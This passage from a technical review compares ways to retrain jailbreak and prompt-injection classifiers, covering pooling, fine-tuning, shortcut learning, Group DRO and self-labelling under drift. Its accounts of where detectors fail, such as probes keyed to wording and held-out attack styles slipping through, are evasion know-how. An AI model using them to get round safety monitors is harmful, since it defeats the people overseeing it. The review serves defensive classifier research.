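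The gambling result doesn't isolate the effect of pooling either. SESG trained all the weights, while AdaptiveGuard trained only a low-rank addition. Ming and colleagues attribute AdaptiveGuard's lower scores to this shallower fit. SESG also trained on its own selection from the batch, though its ablation suggests this made little difference. The models may also have differed in size. The GPT-2 model Yang and colleagues used is a twelfth the size of Sangfor's, and Ming and colleagues don't state which model they used for the comparison.

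On attacks reproduced from published papers, SESG's final classifier caught 89% of those in classical Chinese, and AdaptiveGuard caught 72%. For attacks in symbolic logic, the rates were 86% and 74%. AdaptiveGuard did better on role play, catching 98% compared with SESG's 94%. These rates were calculated from the published F1 scores. On the six general benchmarks, AdaptiveGuard's scores ranged from 3.0 points below SESG's to 1.6 points above, so it shows little sign of severe forgetting.

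A cleaner test would be to continue training Sangfor's deployed classifier on the same examples, once with replay and once without, and compare both results with pooled retraining. The paper does not include this comparison. Its tests on other base models show that SESG works with different models, but they do not show that starting afresh is better than continuing to train the deployed classifier.

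### Mixing and sequential training in content moderation

An older experiment on abusive comments, reported in *A Neighbourhood Framework for Resource-Lean Content Flagging* (Sarwar, Zlatkova and colleagues, 2021), varied fewer things at once. It compared two ways of training the same language model, XLM-R, on about 160,000 labelled comments in English and far fewer in other languages. Sequential training used the English comments first and then those in the target language. Mixed training used both together, repeating the target-language comments until there were as many as in English.

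They regarded forgetting as the risk of sequential training, and objected that mixing relies on proportions chosen by rule of thumb. The table averages their F1 scores over the languages in each of two datasets, and includes a model trained on the target language alone:

| Training | 3 languages, 1,500 to 1,800 training comments each | 6 languages, 400 training comments each |
|---|---|---|
| Target language only | 66.8 | 77.3 |
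| Sequential | 66.7 | 83.6 |
| Mixed | 66.3 | 86.5 |

With at least 1,500 comments in the target language, the English data made no difference on average. With 400, it helped a lot, and mixing was about three points better than sequential training. Each of the 400 comments then appeared about 400 times in every pass through the data, close to the factor of 444 in the example above. This repetition evidently didn't ruin the classifier, although a lower factor may have worked better.

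The three-point advantage is uncertain. Each of the six test sets has only 100 comments, and all six are versions of the same comments in different languages, so they are not independent. Sarwar and colleagues also didn't test the updated models on the original English data, so the experiment doesn't show how much forgetting either method caused.

Other studies measured old skills after fine-tuning but didn't compare it with pooled retraining. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) fine-tuned hate speech detectors on short test cases, each written to check a particular ability. The detectors improved even on kinds of test case left out of training, but did worse on ordinary hate speech data. *UniGuard* fine-tuned a small Qwen3Guard model to judge AI agents' action records and compliance with written policies, tasks on which the model's F1 had been below 10 in two of three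 benchmarks. Its ability to classify ordinary prompts and answers didn't fall substantially. Fine-tuning can therefore cause forgetting or largely avoid it, depending on the training data and method.

### Evidence from malware detection

Developers of malware detectors also face new attacks and growing archives, and they have tested replay on a much larger scale. *On the Limitations of Continual Learning for Malware Classification* (Rahman and Wright, 2022) compared 11 methods for learning from one batch after another with training on all the data together. Nearly all the methods did significantly worse, in some cases by more than 70 percentage points. Replaying a selected 20% of the stored data worked better, and took half as long as training on everything.

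The largest losses may not apply to safety classifiers, because some of the tasks required the detector to add new malware families, while a safety classifier can keep its two labels. But replay would probably still help. *MADAR* (2025) chose old examples for replay that covered the variety of the malware. On AndroZoo, a collection of Android apps, its average accuracy came within 0.4% of full retraining, with 50,000 training samples instead of 680,000.

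These results suggest that a team can get most of the benefit of pooling from a well-chosen part of the old data, but the right share will vary. A rare attack style with twenty old examples could disappear from a 7% sample unless the team selects for variety.

### Continuing from the old weights on pooled data

A team can also combine the two methods by starting from the deployed weights and training on all the data, which is called warm starting. This separates the effect of the starting weights from that of the data. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) describes an experiment in which data arrived in chunks and the researchers trained on everything collected so far. Networks that continued from their old weights did significantly worse than networks trained from scratch.

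The remedy in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) is to shrink the old weights towards zero and add a little random noise before each new round of training. A trained network already has a low loss on old examples, so new examples produce much larger gradients. Shrinking the weights raises the loss on the old examples, so the old and new examples influence training more equally. For a guard model, it would probably be better to move the weights partway back to those of the pretrained base model, since shrinking them all would damage what the model learned from general text.

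*Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023) gives the same difference in gradients as a reason to prefer warm starting. New labels made up less than 1% of the training set, and their large gradients gave them more influence without explicit weighting. This can help if recent malware resembles next month's malware more than older examples do.

The experiments gave mixed results. For one of the methods tested, the paper includes both versions, with 50 to 400 new labels a month on two collections of Android apps. The table gives average F1:

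| New labels per month | APIGraph: from scratch | APIGraph: warm start | AndroZoo: from scratch | AndroZoo: warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 86.4 | 86.3 | 67.2 | 67.5 |
| 100 | 88.4 | 87.2 | 61.2 | 70.9 |
| 200 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 67.7 | 71.2 |
| 400 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 77.9 | 68.0 |

Warm starting did better in five of the eight comparisons, but its average advantage was only 0.6 points, and the two largest differences, both nearly ten points, went in opposite directions. The training data may also have differed between the two methods, because the system used its own model to choose which apps to label each month. A team therefore has little reason to expect better accuracy from either starting point, and can choose between them on practical grounds, such as how easy an update is to undo.

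### Practical trade-offs

| | Pooled retraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Old data needed | The whole archive, or a varied selection | A sample for replay and another for testing |
| Training compute | High, and rising as the archive grows | Often around 1% as much |
| Speed | Hours or days of training | Seconds to hours of training |
| Forgetting | Usually small if old sources keep enough weight | Can be severe without replay or another safeguard |
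| Undoing an old update | Remove its data and retrain once | Return to an earlier version and repeat later updates |
| Auditability | One dataset and one training run | A chain of updates, whose order matters |

The 1% figure comes from dividing the 3,200 examples in the fine-tuning runs of Balashankar's team by the roughly 300,000 that Sangfor's classifier processes in training. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) calls the cost of full retraining prohibitive, but that depends on the classifier. Sangfor's small model trains in only six hours.

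Faster training also saves less time than one might expect, because a typical SESG update would take ten hours even if training took no time. Generating and checking data takes eight of those hours. Fine-tuning saves more time when the classifier is large or the team has to wait for hardware.

Mistakes are clearly easier to undo with pooled retraining. Suppose a team discovers in July that its March batch contained wrong labels, and it has made four updates since. With pooled retraining, it corrects the labels and trains once, whereas with fine-tuning it has to go back to the version from before March and repeat every update from March onwards. Deleting only the LoRA weights from March wouldn't be enough, because the later updates built on them. If the latest update is the faulty one, the team can restore the previous version with either method.

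Even with pooled retraining, a faulty classifier version can influence later versions through the data. In SESG, the deployed classifier helps select the examples for the next update, and those examples stay in the pool. Teams should record which version selected or labelled each example.

The two methods are more evenly matched on auditing. An auditor of a pooled classifier can examine a single dataset and, in principle, repeat the training without a suspicious source, while an auditor of a fine-tuned one has to reconstruct the whole sequence of updates. But each fine-tuning update changes less, so it is easier to tell which batch caused a new error. Pooled retraining can change the classifier's verdicts on prompts unrelated to the new attack, even if its overall accuracy stays the same.

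*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* proposes avoiding both pooled retraining and fine-tuning of the existing classifier. Its system, RouteGuard, trains a separate expert model for each new threat and leaves the existing experts unchanged. A router chooses which expert examines each input. Removing a faulty expert is easy, but developers still have to update the router for each new threat, and the router can also make mistakes or forget earlier training.

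### A quick fix followed by a rebuild

A team can also use fine-tuning for a fast response and pooled retraining for the long term. When a new attack appears, the team fine-tunes the deployed classifier on the new examples, their benign counterparts and a replay sample. If the updated classifier passes the tests for older attacks and benign traffic, the team releases it and adds the new examples to the pool. At regular intervals, the team trains a classifier from the base model on the whole pool and replaces the fine-tuned version with it if it does at least as well.

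Pooled retraining prevents small performance losses from accumulating over many fine-tuning updates. It also lets the team correct labels, remove duplicates and reweight the sources. The team has to save the examples behind every fine-tuning update, with labels that don't come solely from the classifier being replaced.

Fine-tuning and pooled retraining are each better supported by evidence than the combination of the two. Fine-tuning can teach a classifier a new attack quickly, and training on old and new data together usually preserves what it had already learned. In *Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models*, Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues (2023) compared retraining at fixed intervals with retraining only when a change detector found that the data had changed. They concluded that using a change detector and selecting training samples could keep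 malware detectors effective with few resources. Neither their experiments nor Sangfor's included quick fine-tuning between rebuilds.

Until someone tests the combination directly, a team can compare each fine-tuned version with the last pooled one as well as with its immediate predecessor. If performance on older attacks or benign traffic has fallen by more than the team allows, it can retrain on the pool sooner than planned. For a small classifier like Sangfor's, where fine-tuning saves at most six hours, retraining on the pool every time may be simpler.

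## When the largest data sources decide what is learned

Pooled retraining and fine-tuning with replay both combine data sources of very different sizes, and the largest ones can have too much influence on what the classifier learns. This majority-source bias takes two forms, which need different remedies.

In the first form, a large source dominates the average loss. With 50 new attacks among 200,000 old examples, errors on the new attacks barely affect that average unless the team gives them more weight.

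In the second form, the classifier learns to identify an example's source and infers the label from it. Public datasets differ in length, layout and vocabulary, and many contain only harmful or only benign prompts. If all the harmful examples are one-sentence commands and all the benign ones are office emails, a classifier can get every label right by distinguishing commands from emails. Giving a new source more weight doesn't fix this, and can make it worse if that source contains only attacks.

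### How a new form becomes a sign of harm

Suppose a classifier computes its log odds by adding two numbers. The first, r, depends on what the prompt asks for. The second, c, is a constant that it adds to every prompt in a certain new form. The form partly hides the request, so r is only 1 for an attack in this form and −1 for a harmless prompt in it. A team now trains the classifier on 50 attacks in the new form and no harmless prompts in that form:

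| c | Loss per attack | Score of a harmless prompt in the same form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

Raising c always lowers the training loss, because no harmless training prompt has this form. At c = 4 the classifier has learned the attacks almost perfectly, but it also confidently blocks harmless prompts in the same form. If the team adds 50 benign counterparts, the combined loss is lowest at c = 0. The classifier can then improve only by recognising the request better, which means moving the two values of r further apart.

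In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in real probes. They trained each probe on one harmful and one benign dataset, so a prompt's source always predicted its label. They then used GPT-4o to rewrite the harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same grammar and length, for example by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these rewrites as harmful.

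When GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites to remove the original phrasing, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. Paraphrasing may have changed more than the researchers intended, such as sentence length. But the requests were harmless before and after, so the probes were responding to wording.

Wording was also enough to do well on the original data. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was usually more than 95% accurate on known datasets. The probes scored above 98% on those datasets but caught at most 31% of the prompts in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests they had not trained on, and one probe caught none. Wang and colleagues kept the threshold fixed, so some of this drop could come from a general shift in the scores.

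### Holding out whole datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested probes on many more sources and measured their performance by AUC instead of at a fixed threshold. Its benchmark contains 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them harmful. The attacks include jailbreaks, direct harmful requests, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password, while the benign sources range from general instructions to emails from the energy company Enron. For each of four open language models, Fomin trained a logistic regression on the activations at the last token of the user's message.

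Five-fold cross-validation splits the data into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth. Every dataset appears in both training and testing, so a classifier can raise its score by recognising which dataset an example came from. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on all datasets but one and tests on the one left out, repeating this for every dataset. Fomin merged two datasets that used the same system prompt, which left 17 rounds.

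| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, held-out datasets | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

For Llama, the drop means that about one in 11 harmful-benign prompt pairs is ranked in the wrong order, instead of one in 250. Using the datasets' official test splits doesn't avoid the problem, because they come from the same sources as the training data. Llama's AUC on those splits was 0.997.

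Some of the gap may come from how it was calculated. The AUC for held-out datasets pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, so it falls if one probe gives higher scores than another, even if each ranks the examples in its own held-out dataset well. The best threshold varied widely, from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another. But ranking within a single dataset was also sometimes poor, with an AUC of only 0.655 on BIPIA, a set of prompt injections.

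The loss also varied greatly between datasets. The table gives the Llama probe's accuracy on the six with official test splits:

| Dataset | Harmful share | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and injections) | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks) | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
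| Enron (emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (injections) | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (injections) | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

When the probe had not trained on the Enron dataset, it flagged 17% of that dataset's ordinary emails. A likely reason is that two of the large attack datasets contain injections hidden in emails. Without Enron, most of the emails in the training data were attacks, much like the 50 attacks without counterparts in the example above.

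The type of attack doesn't explain the differences. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of direct harmful requests, but the Llama probe caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench when each was held out. It also caught 99% of InjecAgent, a set of injections in the output of software tools, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. A good average over held-out datasets is therefore weak evidence that a probe will catch the next attack style.

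Holding out an entire category of attack made the test harder still. When all direct harmful requests were held out, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%, because AdvBench and HarmBench resemble each other and training on one had helped with the other. Accuracy on jailbreaks fell by only one point when they were held out.

### How much the source gives away

Eleven of the 17 merged datasets have only one label. A classifier that used only a prompt's dataset, and always predicted the more common label there, would be right about 90% of the time (calculated from the published sizes and label shares). Most of the benchmark can therefore be solved without detecting attacks. Datasets with both labels are also affected, with an average gap in accuracy of 12.5 points on five of them.

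Fomin tested whether a prompt's source is recognisable from activations by training another classifier to name the prompt's dataset. With the original activations, it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing among 18 datasets. Accuracy was 96.6% with the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a much longer list of numbers called features. Most features are zero for any given prompt, and each ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept.

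These figures show that a shortcut is available, but the harm classifier doesn't necessarily use it. Differences between sources can also be useful. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) treats each known attack method as a source and measures how far incoming attacks are from each one. Its detector averages the evidence over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm if even the closest source fits badly three times in a row. It detected 46% of unseen sources, and a version that uses the whole history detected 65%. The method assumes that attacks from one source arrive together, which is more realistic for one attacker's session than for a whole company's traffic.

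### The retention of a feature

If a classifier relies on a sign of one particular dataset, that sign should lose its value when the dataset is removed from training. Fomin turned this idea into a measure called retention. Let w_j be the weight of feature j in a classifier trained on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) its weight when dataset i is left out. The retention of the feature is

r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

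A feature whose weight stays near 2 whichever dataset is removed has a retention close to 1. If removing one dataset reduces the weight to 0.06, the retention is 0.03. A negative retention means the feature changed from a sign of harm to a sign of harmlessness, or the reverse.

Shortcuts made up 14 (28%) of the 50 features with the largest weights in the Llama classifier, using a cut-off of 0.5. For Gemma the share was 44%. The Llama share depends heavily on the cut-off, falling to 14% at 0.3 and rising to 56% at 0.7. Of the 14 Llama shortcuts at the 0.5 cut-off, eight were about equally common in harmful and benign prompts. The other six were clearly more common in harmful prompts, so they would have looked like good signs of an attack if judged by frequency alone.

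A feature can also have low retention because only one dataset contains the attack style it correctly detects, so it loses its weight when that dataset is removed. The security researchers' submissions at 0DIN, for example, taught the classifier a style that the public data lacked. Deleting every feature with low retention could therefore remove the classifier's protection against rare attacks.

Fomin also tested whether the 14 features were responsible for the gap. Removing them lowered the average AUC on the datasets with both labels only from 0.867 to 0.866, because other features made up for the loss. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Retention is still a way to find features worth inspecting.

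### Seven fixes that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama and one on Gemma. The changes are in points, measured on held-out datasets:

| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Train on features from which a second network cannot name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight each example by 1 / dataset size | −1.0 |
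| Weight each example by 1 / √(dataset size) | −0.5 |
| Balance the attack categories | −0.8 |
| Balance harmful and benign examples | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Set the shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

The changes appear to be in accuracy, while the 8.4-point gap is in AUC, so they are not strictly comparable. But the Llama probe was only 81.8% accurate on held-out datasets, so it had plenty of room to improve. Class balancing was unlikely to help much because the original probe already used it, and Fomin did not try every setting of each method.

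The second remedy, removing the directions that identify the dataset, reduced accuracy, while removing 16 random directions left it almost unchanged. The effect on individual datasets was much larger. Detection of LLMail, a set of injections in emails, rose by 21 points, while detection of InjecAgent fell by 34. Signs of the source and signs of harm seem to overlap, which makes the problem difficult because removing one also removes part of the other. This overlap is plausible, since an attack's unusual form both distinguishes its dataset and helps the attack work.

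Reweighting can't give the held-out dataset more weight in these tests, because the classifier has no examples from it. The results therefore describe how a classifier performs when an attack style first appears. Weighting may help more than these experiments suggest once a team has, say, thirty examples of the attack and their benign counterparts.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors that compare a prompt's activations with those of reference prompts. One of them, MTK, uses 1,600 references, half of them harmful. The researchers replaced some of the harmful references with prompts resembling a particular attack family, or with other prompts as a control, keeping the set size and test prompts the same. The mix of references substantially changed which attacks MTK caught, and better coverage of one family could mean worse coverage of another. Some families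 had a high AUC but a low detection rate at a strict false positive rate.

Another approach is to change what the protected model computes. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, follow the user's prompt with a short instruction to classify it, and read the model's activations at the end of that instruction. The system then discards the instruction, so the user's answer is unaffected. On held-out datasets, asking for "malicious" or "benign" raised average AUC by 3.8 points for a Llama model, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen. Asking for the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well, so most of the gain seems to come from making the model classify the prompt. David and Fomin don't claim to have removed the gap, and because they calculated AUC differently, their gains can't be subtracted from the 8.4 points.

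### Training for the worst group

If a low average loss can hide failure on a small group, one solution is to minimise the loss on the worst group instead. This method is called group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO. If L_g is the average loss on group g, it looks for the classifier weights θ that achieve

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight q_g and updates it during training:

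q_g ← q_g × e^(η L_g), rescaled so that all the q_g add up to 1

Group weights increase where the loss is high and decrease where the classifier already does well. Unlike a fixed weight for each source, these weights depend on a group's difficulty as well as its size.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested Group DRO on data with misleading signs. In one dataset, a network has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in photographs, and most waterbirds appear in front of water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images are waterbirds on land. In another, a language model judges whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and words such as "never" are more common in contradictions. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group:

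| | Standard training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, trained until the network fits everything | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Birds, stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Sentences, trained until the model fits nearly everything | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Sentences, stopped early | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Group DRO trains a network to lower the loss on its worst group. If the network fits every training example, the loss is close to zero on all groups and the method has almost nothing left to improve, even though the network can still fail on new examples from the small groups. Stopping training early leaves some training errors, and Group DRO then affects how those errors are spread across the groups. Guard models usually train for only a few passes over the data, so Group DRO should suit them.

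On the birds, fixed weights that gave every group equal influence reached 88.0%, close to the 91.4% that Group DRO reached after more tuning. But on the sentences they reached only 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for unweighted training and 77.7% for Group DRO.

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, and it protects only the groups that the team has defined. In the bird data, each group combines a type of bird with a background. For a new attack style, the groups would be the four combinations of old or new form with a harmful or harmless request. If the team has no harmless prompts in the new form, that group is empty, and the new-form attacks become the worst group. Group DRO then raises their weight until the classifier catches them, which it can do most easily by flagging every prompt in the new form.

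An alternative that takes less compute is to retrain only the last layer of a network on data with equal numbers of examples from each group. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) cites earlier work in which this gave results similar to Group DRO's. Last-layer retraining needs fewer group labels, but it still needs examples of all four combinations.

### Giving more weight to mistakes

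A team may not know which examples belong to a neglected group. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, find likely candidates by training a first model for a short time and collecting the training examples it gets wrong, called the error set E. They then train a second model with extra weight λ on those examples:

loss = λ × (sum of losses in E) + (sum of losses outside E)

The method assumes that a briefly trained model learns the easy, misleading signs first and so makes most of its mistakes on groups where those signs fail. Sangfor's SESG also finds examples its deployed classifier gets wrong, but uses them to decide which new examples to keep.

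Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between standard training and Group DRO, on average over four datasets. The dataset closest to safety classification contains online comments, in which toxic remarks often mention particular demographic groups. Worst-group accuracy there was 57.4% with standard training, 69.3% with Just Train Twice and 69.9% with Group DRO. Simply balancing toxic and harmless comments worked about as well as Group DRO, so that is worth trying first.

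The error set is a rough guide at best. For the comments, it contained 97% of the worst group's examples, but these made up only 8% of the set. Suppose a first classifier misses all 50 new attacks and also gets 1% of 200,000 old examples wrong, perhaps because they are mislabelled. The new attacks are then 50 of 2,050 errors. Even with λ at 100, they have only 1.2% of the total weight, while the old errors have about half.

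Just Train Twice also needs some group labels, because the team has to choose λ and the length of the first training run by checking worst-group accuracy on validation data. When Liu and colleagues chose these settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on the birds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, below the 72.6% of standard training. About 120 validation images were enough to choose well, but with half as many, worst-group accuracy dropped to 76.0%.

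### Too few examples to form a group

Both methods have trouble with a source with only a handful of examples. A classifier can memorise five attacks. Their training loss then falls close to zero and Group DRO shifts weight to other groups, although the classifier may still miss the next attack. If the classifier doesn't memorise them, one wrong label accounts for a fifth of the group's loss, and Group DRO keeps raising the group's weight because of an error that training should ignore.

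Sagawa and colleagues partly correct for the difference between training and test loss by adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant. In an experiment with 56 waterbirds on land, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, and the best value of C was 2. For a group of five, the same C would add 0.89, which is more than the loss of 0.69 that a classifier gets by giving every label a probability of one half. Training would then concentrate on the five examples until a large group was doing worse than such a classifier. The team updating the classifier could choose a smaller C, but it would need validation examples from the small group to do so.

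Validation is unreliable with such small groups. Suppose a classifier's true detection rate is 80% for each of 20 sources, and the team has ten validation attacks per source. There is a 49% chance that at least one source will have a measured detection rate of 50% or less. The team could then spend its effort on a "worst group" that looks worse than the others only by chance.

Synthetic expansion makes the groups larger but adds little variety. As a practical compromise, a team can combine closely related styles into one group, as long as it also checks the new style separately. Fomin discusses Group DRO and Just Train Twice, but neither is among the seven remedies Fomin tested on held-out attack datasets.

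### Holding out one type of jailbreak

Some studies report far better results on new attacks. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, fine-tuned BERT to distinguish jailbreaks from ordinary prompts, then removed one type of jailbreak at a time from training and tested on it:

| Type held out | Hand-labelled examples | Share missed |
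|---|---|---|
| Playing a character | 112 | 4% |
| Acting as a superior model | 38 | 0% |
| Claiming special access | 22 | 0% |
| Simulating a jailbroken model | 34 | 4% |
| Appealing to ethics | 10 | 8% |

When all types were in the training data, the classifier missed 1.7% on average, so an unfamiliar type made little difference.

Hawkins and colleagues attribute the variation to how similar the removed type is to the others and how much training data remains. The second, third and fourth types all claim extra privileges for the model, so removing one leaves two similar types in training. Playing a character is the most common type, so removing it leaves the fewest jailbreaks to learn from. Appeals to ethics differ most from the rest, and the classifier missed them most often.

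These explanations are reasonable, but the differences are small and some types are rare. The researchers labelled only part of the data by hand and used another classifier, which was just over 80% accurate, to assign types to the remaining jailbreaks. Some examples of a "held-out" type may therefore have stayed in the training data under the wrong label.

The choice of what to hold out probably matters more. Nearly all the jailbreaks, and all the ordinary prompts listed as training data, came from one earlier collection. Holding out one type of jailbreak therefore left others from the same collection in the training data, and the classifier could still use whatever they had in common with the held-out type. Many of the collection's jailbreaks mention OpenAI or its policies, for example, whatever their type. Fomin held out the source along with the attacks, so the classifier could not learn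 these shared features from it.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports an even higher result for a detector of attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. When each of four attack families was held out in turn, the detector caught 99.98% of attacks on average and raised no false alarms. However, all four families have the same goal, and the benign prompts for training and testing came from the same pool. The drops that Fomin measured are a more realistic guide to performance on a new attack style whose goal and source both differ from those of the old data.

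## Drift over time and classifiers that label their own data

Leaving a dataset out of training shows how well a classifier handles data from an unfamiliar source, but not how fast attacks change in practice. Measuring that requires examples in the order they appeared. Piet and colleagues built such a dataset, JailbreaksOverTime, with about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries from February to December 2023. They used it to test whether a classifier can keep detecting new attacks by training on its own predictions, without new human labels.

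### Ten months of dated jailbreaks

Most of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers used 188 copies of the site's data, saved by the Internet Archive, to estimate how many votes each of 76 jailbreaks had each day. They treated a jailbreak as new on the day its vote count peaked. They then drew ten jailbreaks for each day of the period, which produced 3,000 prompts. On average, half the draws favoured jailbreaks with the most votes, as a novice might, and the rest favoured those gaining votes fastest, as an experienced user might.

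Another 900 jailbreaks came from JailbreakHub, a collection of dated prompts from Discord, Reddit and two other sites. The researchers relabelled the collection and found that only about a third of its 2,674 distinct prompts were jailbreaks that could be used with any harmful request. Most jailbreaks in both sources had no request attached, so the researchers added a different request to each to stop classifiers from memorising the requests.

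The benign queries come from WildChat. To find jailbreaks among them, the researchers had Mistral, an open language model, answer every query. They then read the 1,200 prompts whose answers a moderation tool flagged, and found 54 jailbreaks.

The dates in JailbreakHub and WildChat are real, but those of the 3,000 JailbreakChat prompts are simulated from votes. These prompts were drawn from 76 jailbreaks, of which 74 appear, about 40 times each on average. The collection therefore shows how known jailbreaks gained and lost popularity, which may differ from how people attacked any particular service.

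The fixed detector was trained only on the first month of this collection, and its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months. Its confidence on the jailbreaks fell slowly, which suggested to Piet and colleagues that it could label each week's prompts before the jailbreaks had changed too much.

### Weekly retraining without new human labels

Their continuous detector, a fine-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters, starts from human labels for the first month. Each week after that, the latest classifier labels that week's prompts, and the next classifier trains on all the prompts collected so far.

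| Training | Attacks missed at 1% false positives | Attacks missed at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| First month only | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Weekly, with human labels for every prompt | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Weekly, with the classifier's own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Human labels gave no measurable advantage. The researchers repeated this comparison ten times, and the results with retraining hardly varied.

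Self-labelling worked less well when the first classifier had less to learn from. The next table starts from one week of human labels instead of a month, and gives the share of attacks missed:

| Retraining | Own labels, 1% false positives | Human labels, 1% false positives | Own labels, 0.3% false positives | Human labels, 0.3% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.0% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
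| Weekly | 2.5% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Monthly | 3.3% | 0.2% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Every two months | 3.7% | 0.3% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The short start and the longer retraining intervals made almost no difference when the classifier used human labels. When it used its own labels, it missed more attacks the less often it retrained, and at a 1% false positive rate it did worse than if it had never retrained. The interval mattered much less after a full month of human labels, and the classifier missed 0.3% of attacks in the last month of data whether it retrained weekly or monthly.

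Training on fewer prompts also hurt performance. Piet and colleagues tried keeping only the prompts the classifier was least certain about, since new attacks should be among them. At a 1% false positive rate, the miss rate rose from 0.2% to 2.2% with the most uncertain half of the prompts and to 3.2% with the most uncertain tenth. Sangfor's SESG also favours examples that are hard for its classifier, but their labels are known because SESG generates each one to be harmful or harmless, whereas a classifier that labels its own data is most likely to be wrong about the prompts it is unsure of.

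Label quality also limited smaller models. TinyLlama, which is a third of the size, missed 6.5% of attacks without retraining, 5.4% with its own labels and 0.3% with human labels. The researchers also trained only a small output layer on top of an unchanged Llama model, which is similar to an activation probe. It missed 3.6% without retraining, 4.4% with its own labels and 0.1% with human labels. Both models could learn the new attacks from correct labels but couldn't produce those labels themselves. The researchers ran each variation only once, so differences of about one percentage point may be due to chance.

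### When self-labelling corrects a miss

Retraining a classifier on its own labels can help when something, such as a penalty on large weights, prevents it from fitting every label. The classifier then tends to treat similar examples alike, so correct labels on most of them can override a few wrong ones. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, show that a model with no limit on its weights can fit its own labels perfectly without changing any of its classifications.

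Suppose 100 attacks in a new style arrive every week. In the first week, the classifier catches some of them because they resemble older attacks. After retraining, it gives the whole style one verdict, whichever label most of the style's examples have. The table shows the labels collected in two cases:

| End of week | 60% caught at first: harmful | 60% caught at first: benign | 40% caught at first: harmful | 40% caught at first: benign |
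|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 160 | 40 | 40 | 160 |
| 3 | 260 | 40 | 40 | 260 |
| 10 | 960 | 40 | 40 | 960 |

If the classifier catches 60% of attacks in the first week, retraining corrects its misses and it catches every attack from the second week on. If it catches only 40%, retraining teaches it that the style is benign, and it catches none from the second week on. In that case, correcting 11 labels at the end of the first week would make "harmful" the majority label, but after ten weeks it would take 461 corrections.

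Real classifiers don't treat a style as one unit, and the break-even point doesn't have to be 50%. If the classifier's score equals the share of harmful labels and it flags only scores above 0.9, even the style it caught 60% of the time goes undetected after retraining. Using a lower threshold for labelling than for blocking would help, but it would also label more benign prompts as harmful.

The same calculation shows why frequent retraining helps against gradual change. Suppose the classifier catches all attacks of the kind it last trained on, but its catch rate falls by 15 percentage points for each week that attackers keep changing them. With weekly retraining, it labels 85% of each week's attacks correctly, and training on that correct majority fixes its errors on the rest. After four weeks without retraining, it catches 40% of the latest attacks, so most of them enter the training data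 labelled as benign.

Before its updates, Sangfor's classifier let through most harmful gambling requests in real traffic and blocked most harmless role play. Under the majority rule, training it on its own labels would have made both errors worse.

### How gradual the change has to be

Kumar and colleagues make the condition more precise by requiring every example to move by less than the classifier's margin, the distance between the examples and its decision boundary. A classifier that starts without errors then labels the moved examples correctly. Retraining on these labels restores the margin, so the process can repeat indefinitely. Over many rounds, the examples can move so far that the original classifier would get all of them wrong.

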